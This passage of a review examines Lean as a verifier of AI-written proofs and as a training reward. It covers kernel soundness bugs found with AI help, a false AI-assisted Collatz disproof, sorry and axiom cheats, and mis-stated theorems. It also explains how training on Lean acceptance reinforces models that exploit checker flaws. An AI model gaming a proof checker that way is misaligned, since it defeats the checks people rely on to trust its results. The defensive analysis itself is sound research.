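LeanPRM-Bench is the study's own set of 200 held-out proofs, scored by the share of proofs in which the model gets every label right. These proofs and labels come from the same process as the training data, which favours the model trained on Lean labels. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better tests, because people judged the proofs. The Lean-trained model scored more than nine points higher on both. But it was only slightly useful for choosing between proofs. When it picked one of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K model and 32.4% for a random pick.

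The Lean labels brought almost no improvement on ProcessBench. The researchers attribute this to a difference in how the two standards treat true but unjustified steps. Suppose a solution states without giving a reason that n² + n is always even. If the matching Lean line fails to prove this, LeanPRM labels the step incorrect, but a ProcessBench annotator would accept it because the solution is still valid. A verifier trained on Lean's labels would therefore learn to flag steps that ProcessBench accepts.

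Some evidence supports this. In a separate, longer training run, the number of errors the model reported too early on ProcessBench rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. But the training data changed between the first two measurements, and nobody has checked whether the early reports concern unjustified steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they haven't tested the explanation. Training on the sound steps that LeanPRM labels incorrect could also make a model report errors too early.

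The two training sets also differ in more than the source of their labels. PRM800K consists of short solutions with a final answer, like many of those in ProcessBench, while LeanPRM consists of proofs. The researchers did not train another model on the same proofs with labels from a different judge, such as an AI model, which would have isolated the effect of Lean's verdicts. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on proofs.

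Matching Lean's labels exactly isn't always a sign of better judgement. In 26 of the benchmark's 200 proofs, four commercial models each made at least one labelling mistake by the benchmark's standard. One of these proofs starts with 1,985 numbers and groups them into pairs whose products are perfect squares. Step 5 says how many pairs there must be, and its argument seems sound in words. But the Lean line counts the distinct square roots of the products, and two pairs can share a root, as 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 do, so Lean rejected the step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected to step 6, where the sentences also begin to count roots. The benchmark marks both models wrong, although they arguably read the text correctly.

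### When Lean checks a different claim

Lean's acceptance is reliable only if the Lean statement means the same as the step. In the linear algebra study, the translation changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones. The most common reason was a small slip by the student, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean won't compile a statement like that, so the translating model kept revising it and corrected the student's mistake. If all 22 altered wrong steps had passed, the system would have accepted 23 wrong steps instead of 1.

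Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction and test for it in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions that people had marked as free of errors, and had a language model change each step slightly to make it wrong. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each statement. If it proved the Lean version of a corrupted step, the translation had almost certainly removed the mistake.

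In one corrupted step, the assumptions included 3^x = 5, and the translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the assumptions were contradictory and Lean could prove any conclusion from them, including the wrong one. The same system had correctly made x a real number when translating the original step.

All four specialized translation models often corrected mistakes in this way. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, was also the most likely to repair invalid ones on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, relies on human experts instead of Lean because of the same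 risk. A model can produce a valid formal proof of a weaker or different statement, and it takes an expert to notice.

#### Checking the meaning before using the verdict

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean's verdict on a step only after separately checking what the Lean statement means. They point out that the statement can be too broad. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, a strong prover may prove C directly from A, which doesn't show that either original step is valid.

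Their system, FaithSieve, first splits a proof into single inferences, with instructions not to correct any mistakes. It picks out the suspicious ones, writes down exactly what each has to establish, and translates that claim into Lean. A language model then scores how well the translation matches:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}}$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1. If the premises match perfectly but the conclusion scores only 0.25, the square root is 0.5, and multiplying by an overall score of 0.8 gives a total of 0.4. When a translation scores too low, the system revises it or gives up on that claim.

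If the translation passes, the system tries to prove the claim or its negation. It records a proved claim as passed and a disproved one as refuted. Any other result, including a timeout, is inconclusive and doesn't count as evidence of an error. One of the solver's proofs included the claim that X² + 7 is the sum of the squares of X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. Lean proved this false. At X = 1, for example, the two sides are 8 and 12.

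Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, all written by GPT-4o. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each proof or declared it correct. With GPT-5.4 as its underlying model, FaithSieve matched the students' verdict exactly on 81.43% of the olympiad proofs, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 read the proof and answered on its own. On the university proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. The table shows the olympiad results when the researchers removed parts of the system.

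| Version | Exact match with the experts |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.43% |
| Single inferences, but no formal checking | 73.43% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the proof directly | 72.29% |
| Formal checking with the test of meaning off or loosened | 70.86% |
| Formal checking of whole steps instead of single inferences | 60.86% |

Formal checking added eight points when the system tested the meaning of each Lean statement. Without a strict test of meaning, using Lean's verdicts made the system do slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone.

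The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 alone found fault with 33 of the 153 correct olympiad proofs, and FaithSieve with 14. Each missed 8 of the 197 incorrect ones. This fits the results from the other studies, since a Lean proof of a suspicious step is strong evidence that the step is sound. But FaithSieve does more than call Lean, so some of the improvement may come from its other parts.

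FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens per problem to achieve these gains as a direct answer from GPT-5.4. Using a similar number of tokens to generate repeated answers didn't work as well, at least in a test with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 other reasoning problems. A majority vote over 241 answers matched the reference labels on 51.0% of those problems, while FaithSieve matched them on 61.0%.

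Two human experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found that 20 did not faithfully express the original claim. The system's test of meaning had accepted 13 of those 20. Some were trivially true, some had extra assumptions, and others were weaker than the original claim.

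## Case reports: when a checked proof was wrong or proved something else

The comparisons with human and AI judges assumed that Lean is right about the formal statement it checks. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight flaws that could have let a false proof through, and AI helped find most of them. Some proofs also pass every check but prove something different from what their readers expect.

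### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

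Kumar's proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) traces the error to Lean's kernel, which did not check one of the arguments when handling one complicated kind of type definition. A proof could therefore contain a malformed expression there and go on to prove False, from which anything follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. De Moura, who created Lean, and the other developers pushed a fix an hour later, and a patched version came out the same day.

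Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. For that argument, Kumar's proof used an expression that the older version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version had fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same gap as Lean's because its code for these definitions is a port of the official code. Mario Carneiro is proving lean4lean correct. De Moura expects this work would have exposed the gap, but it had not yet reached that part of the kernel.

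An honest user would be very unlikely to run into this bug. Lean's elaborator catches the malformed expression, so exploiting the bug requires custom code that sends the definition straight to the kernel. The trick was also easy to spot for anyone who read the proof, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kumar published it partly to promote a company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker he helped write. The post offers a bet that within a year an incorrect proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny.

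### The other kernel bugs of that summer

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers patched a different kernel bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a further round in August. Comparator, mentioned in the last column of the table, is a Lean tool that rechecks a finished proof outside the process that built it.

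| Fixed | AI's part | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | GPT-5.6 Sol helped Hulin find the bug | comparator was not affected |
| 28 July (Collatz) | AI helped produce Kumar's proof | an up-to-date nanoda rejects the proof; the older one accepted it |
| by 1 August (several) | OpenAI's cybersecurity AI found the bugs | nanoda caught them all |
| by 21 August (comparing expressions) | OpenAI's internal models found the bug, and an agent wrote two exploits | nanoda rejected both exploits |
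| by 21 August (recognizing propositions) | OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit | nanoda accepted a false proof; the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug |

Some of these bugs were serious only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. Others could still be exploited when a user exported the proof and checked it elsewhere. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and two of the five affected users who ran comparator with only the official kernel.

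Rechecking a proof with the same kernel doesn't catch a mistake in the kernel's logic. The bug in comparing expressions made the kernel's answer depend on earlier comparisons, which could lead it to build a faulty rule for a new type. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* reports that affected kernels rebuilt the same faulty rule when they rechecked the exported proof. Kernels that construct the rule independently rejected it. The bug was present in Lean 4.28.0 and remained in 4.33.0.

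The kernel also depends on ordinary software. The August release fixed a memory fault that, on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, could lead to a proof of False. The fault didn't affect Nanoda, because it doesn't use Lean's memory management. The release also updated the library Lean uses for very large numbers, whose old version gave wrong results in rare cases.

### Whether a smaller kernel would do better

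Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the size of Lean's kernel. Lean builds complicated type definitions into it, and that is where the Collatz bug was. Isabelle derives such definitions from a few basic axioms, using code outside the kernel. A mistake in that code can make a definition fail, but can't prove anything false. Paulson makes a similar complaint about Rocq, where several soundness bugs came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions. (Rocq's developers had their own run of seven reported kernel bugs in March 2026.)

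In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle, too, could be made to prove False, because its checks on definitions missed a kind of circularity. Its developers later fixed this. According to Paulson, Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light and HOL4, two related systems with very small kernels, but far fewer than "certain other systems". No one has compared how hard people, or AI models, have searched each kernel for bugs. Lean's longer list of recent bugs may partly reflect a more determined search, since Lean is now the most popular system among mathematicians and the target of several AI companies.

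Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers, because he knows of no case in which one detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every bug in Selsam's first batch. The two statements are compatible, because nanoda rejected false proofs that people had built to exploit a known bug, which is different from exposing an error in a proof that people believed. The difference hardly matters for a training program, which only needs the second kernel to reject a false proof before the program rewards it.

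### Placeholders, axioms and the manual's four checks

A cheat doesn't need a kernel bug if nobody looks at what a proof assumes. The simplest tool is the placeholder `sorry`. Lean turns it into an axiom, a statement that it takes as true without proof, and prints a warning at the theorem that contains it. A later theorem that relies on the first one gets no warning:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry      -- warning
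theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper     -- no warning
#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The last command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those used by the theorems it depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless. `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing, and any other name means someone has added an assumption. An added axiom can be legitimate, for instance when it stands for a published result that is too hard to formalize. Jason Rute wrote on the Lean community's forum in December 2025 that he would accept a few such cases, but he thought each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

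The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* arranges the available checks in order of strictness.

| Check | What it catches that the previous one misses |
|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | unfinished proofs, `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | `sorry` in an earlier theorem, added axioms |
| Rechecking the stored proofs with `lean4checker` | theorems that some code added without the kernel's approval |
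| comparator, with several kernels | altered statements, hostile code, bugs in a single kernel |

A bad proof can easily get check marks. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines with blue check marks beside it. The security company found the underlying flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's logic, though the trick is visible in the list of axioms.

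Comparator starts from a file, called the challenge, in which someone trustworthy has written the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds this file in a sandbox, where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use. A model that redefined "prime" or changed the meaning of the plus sign would fail this check. Comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then passes it to the kernels.

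The number of kernels that take part has changed quickly. According to an earlier version of the Lean Language Reference page, comparator used only the official kernel. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, included nanoda as an option but left it switched off. Lean 4.35.0 then added four kernels to the standard installation, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Two of them, nanoda and lean4lean, were already familiar. The third, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The fourth, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, which protects against faults in Lean's compiler and memory management.

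Trusting con-leche still requires trusting the official kernel, which checked the proof of its consistency, and Lean's logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures mathematicians about the logic by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. An inconsistency in Lean's logic would therefore be a problem for set theory too.

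#### Why the manual treats AI proofs as possibly malicious

Lean's manual calls a proof honest if its author is trying to produce a valid one, even if they make mistakes. It calls a proof malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, a category that "includes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs." The manual recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and the current version adds "unaligned AI" to the situations that need it.

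The label fits even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone, because a checker receives the same kind of proof from a forger as from a model that stumbles on a trick and repeats it. A person who finds that a strange piece of code makes an impossible goal disappear will usually suspect a bug, but training on acceptance rewards a model for using that code again. The earlier examples of the circular proof with an underscore and the MiniF2F score of 99.83% show how far this can go without a flaw in the kernel.

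### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

No kernel can check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and both sides are 0 when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, although a proof of it would not compile.

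A mistake in the other direction is worse, because it makes a hard theorem easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one in stating the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaces the equation p + q = n with, roughly, p + q − n = 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered condition for every even number from 6 upwards, although their sum equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested. Comparator's website ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six correctly accepted it, because the altered statement is true.

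Sometimes the Lean code covers less than the paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the papers are wrong. But a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

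Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about such code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. Both can be hard to answer. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. The code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

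A Lean proof may differ from the written proof it accompanies even when both have the same theorem statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but it doesn't show that the steps of the written argument are correct.

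### What rare flaws do to a reward

A bug that no honest user would meet in a lifetime can still matter in training, because a model makes a huge number of attempts and the training repeats whatever works. GRPO makes this worse by giving the largest weights to the rarest successes. If a share p of the attempts in a group succeed, every token in a successful proof gets the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

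Each success gets +0.38 when seven of eight attempts succeed, and +2.65 when only one does. So if a model can't find a valid proof of a theorem and one attempt in eight passes because of a flaw, the update reinforces that attempt about seven times as strongly as a correct proof of a theorem the model usually proves.

Mis-stated theorems can also reward the wrong behavior. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so if it were in a training set, a model could earn a reward for it only by exploiting a flaw in the checking. The altered Goldbach conjecture would reward a model for relying on the fact that subtraction stops at zero, a habit that doesn't help with actual number theory. A developer can deliberately include some statements known to be false to test the checking, since any accepted proof of one reveals a flaw.

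Verdicts on single tactics are less secure than verdicts on whole proofs, because comparator and, in most cases, Lean's kernel check only finished proofs. How much this matters depends on the reward. In Kim and Yun's scheme, a tactic wrongly judged sound in a failed proof avoids only an extra penalty of 0.05, because the full reward requires the whole proof to pass. Rajaee and colleagues rewarded each tactic as it ran, giving 1.95 for closing a goal. A tactic that falsely closed its goal would earn the full 1.95 unless the interface checked the new term.

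De Moura responds to the Collatz case by arguing that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs. The record mostly supports him. Nanoda stopped all of Selsam's first batch and both exploits of the comparison bug, and developers fixed the flaws within hours or weeks. But two false proofs got past both kernels in about a month, and these cases show that the number of kernels means little by itself. A current copy of nanoda would have caught the Collatz proof, but adding lean4lean would not have helped, because it shared code with the official kernel. A current nanoda missed the false proof that used the bug in recognizing propositions, which lean4lean would probably have caught. A training run that started with last month's kernels and never updated them would have been exposed to both false proofs.

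A model in training also has an advantage over an outside attacker. If its reward depends on two kernels agreeing, it gets feedback on the pair, and training would reinforce any exploit that both accept. In 2025, Jason Rute argued that a failure of a secure checking tool should cause as much alarm as a kernel bug, even if the fault lies outside the kernel. That rule also makes sense for training, where a false acceptance changes the model as well as the result. Most known exploits need custom programs, so restricting the code a model may write would block many of them. De Moura calls removing such programs from Lean misguided, because a determined attacker has other routes and the kernel must be able to reject bad input by itself. A training environment can still apply the restriction as a second barrier, as LeanTree does by banning `apply?`.

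For short proofs, the extra checks take little time. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and a developer needs to run the additional kernels only on proofs that Lean has already accepted. Very long proofs, which people are least able to read, are also harder to recheck. According to de Moura, the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has passed 50 million lines.
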